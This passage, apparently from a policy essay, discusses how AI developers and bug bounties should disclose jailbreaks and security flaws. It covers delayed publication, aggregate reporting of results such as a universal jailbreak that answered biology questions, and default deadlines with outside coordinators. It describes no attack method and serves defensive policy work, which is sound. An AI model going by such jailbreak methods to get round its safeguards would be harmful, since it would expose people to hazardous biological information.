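Full publication after a delay suits a flaw that a developer can fix completely. Check Point, for example, published the details of the ChatGPT data leak 38 days after OpenAI finished fixing it. Customers learned that their files had been at risk, and other developers could look for the same hidden channel in their own products.

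Sharing biological jailbreaks privately while publishing the dates and results would keep most of the benefits of openness without releasing a method. Pesoli and colleagues propose something similar for software flaws found by AI. They want each search to come with information such as the number of reports submitted and accepted, their severity, the hours spent on validation and whether a patch exists. They note that totals for a whole campaign needn't reveal sensitive details.

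A safety bounty could publish the same figures, plus the total hours of testing. For each accepted report, it could give the kind of harm, the dates of the report and the repair, and test results from before and after the repair. An entry might record that a universal jailbreak got answers to eight of ten biology questions, that the developer fixed the vulnerability in 17 days, and that the original method and 20 variations then got no answers. Attackers would learn almost nothing useful from such an entry. If the developer also published the number of unsuccessful hours, people could judge whether a month with few accepted reports reflected strong safeguards or few testers.

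Publication delays need a limit too. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish security flaws and asks only to coordinate the timing, but researchers must wait for its written notice, and it sets no limit on that wait. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for repairs. A company acting in good faith could let such a delay run for years because the repair never became urgent.

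With a default publication date, the developer would have to explain why it needs more time. For dangerous methods, the entry could be published on that date without the method, while a coordinator such as CERT or UK AISI keeps the method and reruns it against the repaired model. The public would then get a result from someone other than the developer. The coordinator would need the developer's permission to test and staff who can handle hazardous material.
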